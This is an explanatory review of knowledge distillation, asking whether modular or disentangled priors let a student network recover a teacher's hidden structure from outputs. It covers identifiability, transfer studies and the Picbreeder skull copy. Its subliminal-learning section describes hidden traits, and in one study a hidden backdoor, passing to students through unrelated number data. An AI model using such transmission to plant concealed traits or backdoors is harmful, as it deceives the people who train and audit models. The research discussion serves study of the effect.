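# Can modular and disentangled priors recover a teacher network's hidden structure from its outputs?

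## What a teacher's outputs reveal and what they leave open

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the values they compute for a given input form the network's internal representation of it. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to a set of targets.

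A network's training targets usually come from labelled data, but another network, called the teacher, can supply them to the network in training, called the student. Engineers call this procedure knowledge distillation and mostly use it to compress a large model into one that takes less computation to run. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat", to which a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. These probabilities show that this cat looks rather like a fox, which the label does not. The standard training objective has one term for errors on the true label and another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

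Neither term refers to anything inside the teacher. Fang and colleagues describe later methods that add terms to match hidden layers directly, but those methods need access to the teacher's internals. A student that has only the teacher's outputs may reproduce every one of them without reproducing the teacher's hidden structure, meaning the parts, factors and symmetries through which the teacher computes those outputs.

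Researchers need to know a teacher's hidden structure to check whether a student has recovered it, so they often build the teacher themselves. For instance, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used a modular teacher that they fully controlled in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*. The teacher can also be a program instead of a network, such as one that renders images from a list of hidden factors like an object's colour and size.

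### Modular and disentangled representations

In a modular representation, separate parts do separate jobs, so one part can be changed or reused elsewhere without disturbing the rest. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines modularity as a correspondence between a system's strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. This definition combines two properties, and a network can have one without the other. A network is modular in architecture if its designer has divided it into blocks with few connections between them, and modular in function if its different parts do different jobs.

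Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modular wiring leads to specialised function in a toy network. They gave each of two small blocks its own handwritten digit and varied the number of connections between the blocks. Even in networks that scored as highly modular on the usual measure of wiring, the blocks specialised only weakly. Functions may also separate inside a network that nobody divided into blocks. For that reason, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) defines a module by its function, as a subset of weights that performs a specific task, and looks for such subsets in ordinary trained networks.

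The parts need not be single neurons either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three levels of functional modularity. At the unit level, different neurons do different jobs. At the orthogonal level, different jobs use orthogonal directions in activation space, which a rotation can align with the axes. At the linear level, the directions need not be at right angles, and any bounded invertible linear map may separate them. The test at each level is to delete the part thought to serve one job and check whether the network can still do the other, then do the reverse.

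In one of their recurrent networks, which had a smooth activation function, they compared two tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The score for selective damage was 0.00 when they deleted individual neurons, but rose to 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Someone inspecting that network neuron by neuron would have concluded that it had no modules.

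A disentangled representation gives each underlying factor of variation its own unit or group of units. Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, note that the field has no widely accepted definition, though most definitions require that each dimension encode at most one factor and that the whole representation encode all of them. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, relax the first requirement from single dimensions to groups of units. They call a group a module when every state it can take is compatible with every state the other units can take. One can then record the group's values while the network generates one image, paste them in while it generates another, and still get an image of the kind the network produces.

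Modularity and disentanglement overlap heavily, but modularity is mainly about which part of a network does which job, while disentanglement is about where the network stores information about each factor. For example, a hidden layer could represent colour and size in separate units and pass both to a later layer that mixes them.

### Implied, undetermined, or never there

A teacher's outputs can fail to show a piece of its structure for three reasons, which have very different consequences for a student.

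The outputs may imply the structure without displaying it. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label y by taking a last hidden vector f(x), multiplying it by a vector g(y) that belongs to the label, and normalising the exponentials:

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

The difference between the log-probabilities of two labels equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y′)). If the label vectors are known, this is a linear equation in f(x), and enough such equations determine f(x). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) restates a theorem for the case where the label vectors are also unknown. If two models of this form assign identical probabilities to every label on every input, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires a diversity condition, which says roughly that the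 hidden vectors and the label vectors spread out over the whole space. It covers only the last hidden layer, and the earlier layers may differ in any way.

The number of outputs the student gets also affects how much can be inferred about the teacher. To save storage, engineers often keep only the k largest probabilities for each word that a language model predicts. These yield k − 1 equations for a hidden vector with d unknowns. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) restates that k must be at least d + 1 to determine the hidden vector, even when the label vectors are known. For a teacher with 4,096 hidden dimensions and 100 stored probabilities per word, the hidden vectors that fit those probabilities form a space of at least 3,997 dimensions.

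Exact agreement matters here as well. In the same 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their hidden layers. In their construction, both models put nearly all the probability on the same label for each input but arrange the remaining labels differently, so they disagree only on probabilities too small to affect the divergence. The squared difference between the logits, the raw scores before normalisation, is a better measure. In the follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that a small enough difference forces the hidden layers to be close to linearly related. A student can therefore lose structure that the teacher's outputs contained because the training objective gave that structure almost no weight.

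The outputs may also leave the structure undetermined, because different internal structures can produce exactly the same outputs. More data cannot resolve this, because if two candidate students give the same output on every possible input, any measure of fit based on outputs scores them equally on any dataset. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between the two students is exactly 1, so the data leave their prior odds unchanged.

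When several solutions fit the teacher's outputs equally well, the student's inductive prior determines which one it learns. An inductive prior is anything apart from the data that makes a learner prefer one of these solutions over another. It can be an architecture, a penalty on the weights, the initial weights or the optimiser. A student always has one, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding hidden factors in unlabelled images also requires an added assumption, because infinitely many generative models could have produced the same images.

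Finally, the teacher itself may lack the structure, because a network can draw a symmetrical picture without a symmetrical mechanism. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy an evolved network's drawing of a skull. The trained network drew a nearly symmetrical skull, but its hidden layers showed no sign of the symmetry. If this network served as a teacher, and a student learned to draw both halves of the skull with one shared mechanism, the student might well be easier to modify than its teacher. But it would have developed a new mechanism rather than recovered one from the teacher.

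### A rotated hidden layer

Two numbers in and two numbers out are enough to see how an undetermined structure behaves. Let the teacher be a linear network, with no nonlinear functions, that copies its input (x1, x2) to its output through two hidden units. Both of its weight matrices are the identity, so the hidden units simply hold x1 and x2. The student has the same shape, but its first matrix rotates the input by 45 degrees and its second rotates it back:

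- teacher's hidden units: h1 = x1, h2 = x2
- student's hidden units: h1 = (x1 − x2)/√2, h2 = (x1 + x2)/√2
- student's outputs: y1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 = x1, y2 = (h2 − h1)/√2 = x2

For the input (3, 1), the teacher's hidden units hold 3 and 1, while the student's hold about 1.41 and 2.83. Both networks output (3, 1), and their outputs also match on every other input. But if we delete the first hidden unit from each network, the teacher outputs (0, 1) and the student outputs (2, 2), with the average of the two inputs in both places.

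Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. Multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second by Q's inverse leaves the outputs unchanged. Spare hidden units, or inputs that are irrelevant to the task, allow even more freedom. They found a perfect solution to a small classification problem whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Nonlinear networks have comparable freedom. In one with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, the researchers made the hidden activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

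A teacher is identifiable if all solutions that fit the data perfectly share the same hidden structure, up to a stated class of harmless changes. Whether the small teacher is identifiable therefore depends on which changes count as harmless. If any invertible linear mixing counts, the outputs already identify the teacher, because every student with two hidden units that copies it perfectly has such a mixture of x1 and x2 in its hidden layer. Researchers call this linear identification. If only reordering the units and flipping their signs count, the outputs do not identify the teacher, and a prior has to choose among the remaining solutions.

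A common prior is a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The teacher has four weights equal to 1 and four equal to 0, so its total is 4. The student has eight weights of size 1/√2, each of which squares to 1/2, so its total is also 4. The penalty does rule out some solutions. For example, doubling one incoming weight of the teacher and halving the matching outgoing weight doesn't change the outputs but raises the total to 6.25. Rotating the hidden layer, though, leaves the total unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the sum of squared weights determines the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network only up to a rotation or reflection.

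A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, by contrast, still gives the teacher 4 but gives the student eight times 0.707, or about 5.66. For a rotation by an angle θ the total is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is smallest when the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees. No network with two hidden units that reproduces the teacher's outputs perfectly, rotated or otherwise, scores below 4, and the only ones that score exactly 4 keep x1 and x2 on separate units. A student that trains on the outputs and minimises this penalty therefore recovers the teacher's internals exactly, except for the order and signs of the hidden units.

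Now suppose that the teacher was the rotated network. Its outputs are the same, so the student trains on the same data and the penalty leads to the same separated solution, but this time the student's internals don't match the teacher's. The student still fits the outputs perfectly, and nothing in its training could have exposed the mistake. The absolute-weight penalty favours separated networks whatever the teacher was, so recovering a separated teacher is evidence that the prior suited that teacher. Expecting the same success with an unfamiliar teacher would require further evidence about that teacher.

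### What this means for generalisation

The two copying networks give the same output on every input, so choosing the one with the teacher's structure cannot by itself improve test performance. The choice could matter if someone later prunes the network, edits it or trains it further. Hidden structure can affect generalisation directly only if the training data also leaves some outputs undetermined.

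Suppose the copying student trains only on inputs whose two numbers are equal. The true rule still fits, but so does a rule that sends x1 to both outputs, and the two rules disagree on the new input (1, 0). The prior now selects the function as well as its internals, and it may select badly. The absolute-weight penalty is about 2.83 for a student with a single active hidden unit feeding both outputs, compared with 4 for the separated network. The single-unit student has the lower penalty, but its two outputs are always equal, so it can never get (1, 0) right. The same penalty selected the correct structure when x1 and x2 varied separately in the training data. This is a problem for compositional generalisation, which means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts seen in training. Testing for it is one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses kinds of cases excluded from training.

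Good test results are weak evidence of recovery for a related reason. Braun and colleagues show that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include some with almost arbitrary hidden layers, because the error depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights, unlike noise in the inputs, narrows the choice to solutions in which the data determine the similarities between hidden representations, though the representations themselves are again determined only up to rotation.

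### Checking a student against its teacher

When the teacher is known, researchers can check what a student has recovered in three main ways. These checks can disagree, as they do in the copying networks.

A weight sweep varies one weight of a trained network to show how the output changes. Raising an incoming weight changes only one output in the separated network, but both in the rotated network. Kumar and colleagues rely heavily on this kind of test. They also consider the objection that a rotation alone might account for the disorder they found in the skull's copy, and answer it partly with sweeps along random directions in weight space, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

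Aligning modules means searching for the best match between the student's modules and the teacher's, then measuring the remaining mismatch. The result depends on which transformations the search allows. The rotated student matches the teacher perfectly if the search allows rotations, but not if it can only reorder units and flip signs.

Linear decodability is how well a linear map can read a hidden factor off a network's activations. It is the easiest of the three measures to compute and the easiest to score well on. A linear map recovers x1 from the rotated student without error, as (h1 + h2)/√2, so both networks get a perfect score. The score can also be misleading about new combinations of factors. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) notes that features are often decodable in models that fail on unseen pairings, because a readout that works for familiar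 pairings may need examples of all the other pairings.

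## What passes through outputs without a modular prior

Most distillation experiments use students with no built-in preference for modules or separate factors. These students still learn more from a teacher than its outputs on the training data. A modular prior therefore helps with recovery only if it adds to what students learn without it.

### A teacher's architecture seen through its outputs

A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a shape produces the same pattern of activity wherever it appears, shifted to match its position. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so learning to recognise a digit in the centre barely helps it recognise the same digit near the edge.

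In *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) tested whether a fully connected student can get the benefit of the convolutional design from outputs alone. They trained a convolutional teacher on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities without the true labels. The tests included resized and shifted digits, which were absent from the training data.

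| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained on labels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected, trained on labels | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, with a fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected, with a convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |

Distillation can help a student whatever the teacher's architecture, so the fully connected teacher serves as a control. Distillation from it accounts for 4.5 of the 11 points the student gained on resized digits and 2.2 of the 13.7 points on shifted ones. The rest of the gain depended on having a convolutional teacher.

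Even so, the student got about half of the shifted digits wrong. Weight sharing makes position nearly irrelevant to the convolutional network, so a student that had recovered weight sharing should have scored close to 98%. The student seems to have learned some tolerance to displacement from the teacher's outputs, but not the weight sharing that produces it in the teacher.

Abnar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. The task was to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is misleading. The teacher was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and stores information in a fixed-size memory. The students were Transformers, which can access all the words at once. A standard Transformer reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 96.0% when trained on the LSTM's outputs, closing about a quarter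 of the gap to the LSTM's own 97.7%.

Two other students already had part of the LSTM's structure. One was a Transformer that could only look backwards from each word, and training on the LSTM's outputs closed about 60% of this student's gap. The other also reused the same weights in every layer, and its gap shrank by about 70%. The original gaps were small, at most 2.3 points, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that outputs convey the benefits of an architecture best to a student that already has part of it.

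The researchers also compared the networks' last hidden layers. They recorded each network's layer on a set of examples, computed the dot product between every pair of examples, and compared the resulting tables across networks. By this measure, fully connected students of a convolutional teacher became more similar to convolutional networks, and Transformers that learned from LSTMs became more similar to LSTMs. The size of the change is hard to judge because the results are presented as two-dimensional maps of the networks, not similarity scores. Rotating a hidden layer leaves every dot product unchanged, so this measure would treat the separated and rotated copying networks of the previous section as identical. It therefore can't show whether a student has its teacher's modules.

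### Invariances, weaknesses and shortcuts

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for more specific properties that pass from teacher to student. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained their students on both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The student, a smaller convolutional network, trained only on photographs with normal colours. They then measured how often each network gave the same answer for a photograph and a recoloured version of it. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time, a student trained without a teacher 71.3%, and the distilled student 82.1%, about halfway between the other two. Students of a teacher that had trained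 on normal colours scored considerably lower, so the improvement came from this teacher's invariance to recolouring, not from distillation in general.

Weaknesses also passed from teacher to student. An adversarial image contains small changes, computed from a network's own weights, that cause the network to misclassify it. Adversarial images that fooled the teacher also fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a test with another teacher and student, adversarial images made for an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, which suggests that distillation hadn't made the students more vulnerable to adversarial images in general.

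Here too, transfer was limited when the teacher and student had different architectures. A convolutional student of a Transformer teacher was no more vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial images than an independent student, and it inherited less colour invariance than it would have from a convolutional one.

Ojha and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A teacher's probabilities reflect how far each image lies from the boundaries between classes, and a student that matches enough of these distances ends up with similar boundaries. It will then respond similarly to images near the training data, whatever its internal parts are. One of their comparisons supports this emphasis on outputs, because students that matched a middle layer of the teacher gained little colour invariance, and the gain grew as the matching moved closer to the outputs. A student can copy a middle layer but process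 it differently afterwards, so access to a teacher's internals doesn't automatically make a student behave more like it.

Similar boundaries on the training data can also come from quite different mechanisms. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues built images with three separate clues to the correct class: a photograph, a picture of an item of clothing and the position of a box of random pixels. They removed or randomised one clue at a time to find out which ones a network relied on. They trained teachers and students on every combination of clues, which gave 49 pairs of datasets.

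When both the teacher's and the student's data contained the box, the student learned to use the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing, just as its teacher had. But a student could also learn to use the clothing when its teacher had not, if the clothing and the box appeared together in the student's data. The teacher's answers were then correct because of the box, and the student could reproduce them from the clothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that matching outputs mainly passes on the simplest mechanisms in the distillation data, which need not be the teacher's.

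They also penalised differences between the two networks' derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when a pixel changes slightly. This penalty still uses only the relation between inputs and outputs, but it covers the neighbourhood of each training image as well as the image itself. It often made the student more faithful to its teacher, though it didn't transfer the mechanisms perfectly.

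### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can learn useful features even from an untrained teacher. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained students, without labels, to match the outputs of randomly initialized teachers of the same architecture on ordinary images. They then measured the quality of each network's features by linear decodability, freezing the network and using labels to train a linear classifier on its internal activations.

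On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier reached 35.5% accuracy on the features of one random teacher and 46.0% on those of its student. For a second architecture, the figures were 36.6% and 52.0%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 39.0%, so the images were harder to classify from the random teachers' features than from pixels, and easier from the students' features. Students trained on a different image collection did about as well on CIFAR-10, at 46.1% and 52.5%.

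These students cannot have recovered learned structure, because their teachers had none. They didn't simply copy the teachers either. In the main experiments, each student started almost exactly at its teacher's weights, with a perfect match nearby. Training instead moved it to a different solution that matched the teacher less closely but had better features.

When Sarnthein and colleagues replaced the images with random noise during distillation, the student's features did not improve, and more images gave better features. Students that started from random weights independent of the teacher's still improved on their teachers, but by less. The researchers attribute the gain to the training dynamics, the route the optimiser takes through the possible weights.

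The optimiser can also explain why students of trained teachers sometimes outperform them, even when both have the same architecture. The standard optimiser is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. It learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones, and Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, show that distillation exaggerates this tendency. They prove it for linear regression. If λ is the strength of a pattern (an eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the training examples), then after training for a time T, the teacher has learned this fraction of it:

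1 − exp(−λT)

A student that trains for a time t on the teacher's outputs learns the product of two such fractions:

(1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT))

If a strong pattern has λ = 1 and a weak one has λ = 0.1, then after both networks train for a time of 2, the teacher has learned 0.86 of the strong pattern and 0.18 of the weak one, while the student has learned 0.75 and 0.03. When the teacher had learned 0.75 of the strong pattern, the same amount as the student, it had already learned 0.13 of the weak one, about four times as much as the student. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same exaggeration in small nonlinear networks.

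The student's tendency to leave out weak patterns helps if they are mostly noise, but it could make hidden structure harder to recover, because a part of the teacher that affects only a few outputs may look like a weak pattern.

A student may also outperform its teacher because it already has better features. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability and found that GPT-4 outperformed that model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

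For example, suppose a weak teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Pretraining has given the student an internal feature that always matches the right answer, and fine-tuning only has to determine how the student uses it. Following the feature matches 80% of the teacher's labels, while reversing it matches 20%, so training selects the correct rule. The student then answers every question correctly and disagrees with its teacher on the 20% that the teacher gets wrong.

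If the teacher's mistakes did follow a pattern, for example if it got every question containing "not" wrong, a student with a feature for "not" could fit all the labels by copying the mistakes. In either case, the student does not need to learn how the teacher works, because the labels only select among features the student already has.

### Subliminal learning

The trained teachers in these experiments gave outputs about the task that the researchers tested. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trained teacher can also pass on a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they prompted a language model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student on those numbers, the student sometimes acquired the trait, even though the data never mentioned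 it. They called this subliminal learning.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with an open model of seven billion parameters. A student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a version with handwritten digits that is much easier to analyse. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs have no targets, but they change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs, on images of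 random noise. The researchers then test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

Kitkana and Arora ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). On average, the students classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

#### The argument from one gradient step

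A short calculation shows why shared initial weights make this possible. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both networks start, and let g be the gradient of the teacher's digit error at θ₀, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest. The teacher takes one small step of size ε against it:

θ_T = θ₀ − εg

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's step changes its auxiliary outputs by −εJg. The student, still at θ₀, now takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its auxiliary outputs and the teacher's. That step is

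Δθ = −ηε JᵀJg

To find its effect on the digit error, we take the dot product with g:

g · Δθ = −ηε ‖Jg‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student's step can't increase the digit error. The error stays the same only if the teacher's step had no effect on the auxiliary outputs for the chosen inputs. The student needs no information about digits, because the teacher's auxiliary outputs contain some information about the direction in which the teacher moved, and the student's weights respond to it in the same way.

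The argument no longer holds if the student starts from different weights. Most of the difference between the two sets of auxiliary outputs then comes from the unrelated starting points rather than from the teacher's training. The student's step no longer contains g in a form that produces a square, so it may just as easily increase the digit error as reduce it.

The guarantee covers only one training step, but real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the student's actual gradient and the gradient of the digit error throughout training. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of the steps but averaged only 0.0075, which means they were nearly perpendicular on average. To test whether this slight agreement mattered, they removed the shared component from the student's gradient whenever it was positive. The students' accuracy fell to 10.1%, but they matched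 the teacher's auxiliary outputs practically as well as before, so the training objective did not distinguish them from the students that could classify digits.

#### Different starting weights

Li and colleagues tested the effect of initial weights in a digit network with a single hidden layer. Students that started with their teacher's initial weights reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for students that started with different ones. When they let the student update only the weights from the hidden layer to the auxiliary outputs, accuracy was 8.4%, the same as without distillation. When they froze the output weights and updated only the earlier ones, accuracy was 73.1%. The ability to classify digits had therefore passed through the shared hidden layer.

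Shared initial weights are a strong inductive prior in the previous section's sense. A student that starts from the teacher's initial weights tends to move towards internal arrangements near the teacher's. This can work without a preference for modules, but it normally requires access to those initial weights, which someone studying an unfamiliar teacher may not have.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in a digit experiment that the starting weights need not match closely. The effect depends on compatible output heads, the final weights that turn hidden activations into outputs. A fresh set of initial weights normally changes the heads too, so a failure like the one in Li and colleagues' test doesn't show whether the heads or the other weights were responsible.

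Traits can pass between language models with quite different histories. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal and varied what the two models had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. Among small Pythia models, 97% of runs succeeded when teacher and student came from the same base model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia models and OLMo, a family with a different architecture, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. All of these rates were well above chance, so shared initial weights aren't necessary,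 though they made a large difference in Pythia.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models when the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. Those probabilities include animal names even when the training text does not. When the researchers kept only the ten most likely words at each position and left animal names out of the training objective, the transfer dropped sharply. Much of the transfer in this setting was therefore ordinary distillation of a preference visible in the teacher's probabilities.

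The number sequences may also transmit the trait through simple number frequencies rather than internal structure. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number, regardless of context. These preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A student that responds to number frequencies picks up a statistical trace of the trait but little information about how the teacher represents it.

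Researchers disagree about what happens inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's activations that shifts its behaviour. This explanation fails for digits, where a student that could learn only such constant shifts stayed close to 10%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the language-model effect to low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights that are trained instead of the original weights. However, Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than broader meaning. That result is the closest these language-model experiments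 come to recovering a teacher's internals.

Students can acquire more than simple preferences in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students learned to predict the outputs of a randomly initialised network and acquired a hidden backdoor, although the results were sensitive to details of the setup.

A teacher's outputs can contain information about a trait even when students trained on them fail to learn the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a prompt that would account for a teacher's data. The method approximately recovered the teacher's original prompt, even from data that had hardly changed students' behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning.

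### Which prior did the work

Abnar and colleagues also ran their digit experiment in the opposite direction, with a fully connected teacher and a convolutional student. The student scored 97.6% on shifted digits, whereas fully connected networks trained on labels scored only 37.3%. The student's architecture therefore influenced the result much more than the teacher's did. This probably also explains why Ojha and colleagues' convolutional students inherited so little from Transformers.

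In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training's tendency to settle on the simplest clue in the data decided the outcome. Sarnthein and colleagues' students got their features from the optimiser acting on real images, with help from a starting point near the teacher. Weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student's pretraining. In the digit version of subliminal learning, the effect came from the initial weights, possibly through the output heads alone.

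Initial weights can also carry some of the benefit of an architecture that the student doesn't have. In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) adjusted an untrained shallow network until its hidden layers arranged a set of inputs similarly to those of an untrained deeper network. They then discarded the deeper network and trained the shallow one normally. Its accuracy on ImageNet improved by up to about four percentage points, whereas aligning it with an untrained network of its own architecture had little effect. But the method compares hidden layers directly, so a student that has only its teacher's outputs can't use it.

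## The Picbreeder skull and its copy

For most of the students described so far, researchers could only infer what happened inside from test scores and similarity measures. The networks in Kumar and colleagues' skull experiment are small enough that researchers can inspect every hidden unit in the teacher and the student. The student also had an unusually good chance of recovering its teacher's structure, because its architecture matched the teacher's and it trained on every pixel of the teacher's picture.

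### Networks that draw one picture

The teacher and student are both compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which Kenneth Stanley, one of the four researchers, introduced in 2007. A CPPN maps a pixel's position to its colour. Its inputs are the coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), the scaled distance from the centre (d = 1.4√(x² + y²)) and a constant. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel draws a picture that shows its entire output. Each hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too.

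The units of a CPPN apply various functions, including sines, cosines and a Gaussian bump, 2exp(−z²) − 1. These functions make some regularities easy to produce. For example, a unit that applies the bump to x outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive x only through this unit, they draw the same thing on the left and the right, and changing one of their weights changes both sides together. A weak extra connection from x makes the two sides differ slightly, as they do in the skull. But a network can also draw the same picture with one set of units for the left half and another for the right, and then changing a weight will usually spoil the symmetry.

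### Breeding without a target

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016 and let people breed pictures. A user looked at 15 pictures, each generated by a different CPPN, and chose one or more as parents. The site then made random changes to the parents' CPPNs, sometimes combining two of them, to produce the next 15 pictures. Its algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a unit or a connection. Users could publish a picture at any point, and others could continue breeding from it.

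Most CPPN pictures are shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of recognisable ones by following whatever interested them instead of a fixed target. If an egg began to look like a teapot, the user could pursue the teapot. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the family tree of 9,758 published pictures and traces one car back through a frog and an eye to a face. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also appeared before anything looked like a skull.

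### Training the copy

Kumar and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would find the same internal structure from the finished picture alone. They first kept the evolved wiring, which is sparse and irregular, with some connections that skip several layers. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the skull, but all three runs got stuck far from the target. The teacher's wiring was therefore no help as an inductive prior by itself, because the optimiser couldn't find weights to go with it.

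They then converted the evolved network into one with ordinary layers, in which each unit receives input only from the previous layer, and from every unit in it. They sorted the evolved units into layers by order of computation. Where a layer used a value from several layers back, they added units that pass the value along unchanged. They set the weight of any connection that the evolved network lacked to zero. The converted network performs the same computation as the original, so at least one setting of its weights draws the skull the way the evolved network does.

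The researchers gave the student this layered architecture, including each unit's function, and again started from random weights. They trained it for 100,000 steps on every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture, minimising the squared error in colour. This time training succeeded, and the student's skull looked the same as the teacher's. They copied an evolved butterfly and an evolved apple in the same way.

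### Two skulls, unit by unit

The converted skull network has only 24 hidden units whose pattern differs from every pattern in earlier layers. Many of the others just pass a value along. The copy has far more distinct patterns. But this difference is weak evidence of disorder, because randomly initialised units are unlikely to duplicate one another and nothing in the training encourages duplication.

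In the evolved network, the skull's symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. In the copy, it appears only in the output and in none of the 12 hidden layers. Particular units in the evolved network correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and each feature appears once and affects the whole picture.

Weight sweeps show a similar contrast. Varying one weight in the evolved skull's network changes the height of the mouth, and varying another makes one eye wink while leaving most of the face unchanged. Sweeps in the copy distort the skull in ways that break its symmetry and correspond to no recognisable feature.

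The evolved butterfly stays symmetrical under most weight sweeps, while its copy builds the left and right wings separately from fine, irregular patterns. The evolved apple network represents the background, the body and the stem separately, and changing a single weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the copy, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem, and the stem's colour shifts along with the background.

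Kumar and colleagues call the copies' organisation a fractured entangled representation (FER). Fracture means a network represents one concept in several redundant pieces, such as the two wings of the butterfly. Entanglement means separate concepts interfere with each other, as the stem and the background do in the apple. The evolved networks come close to the opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), which represents each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

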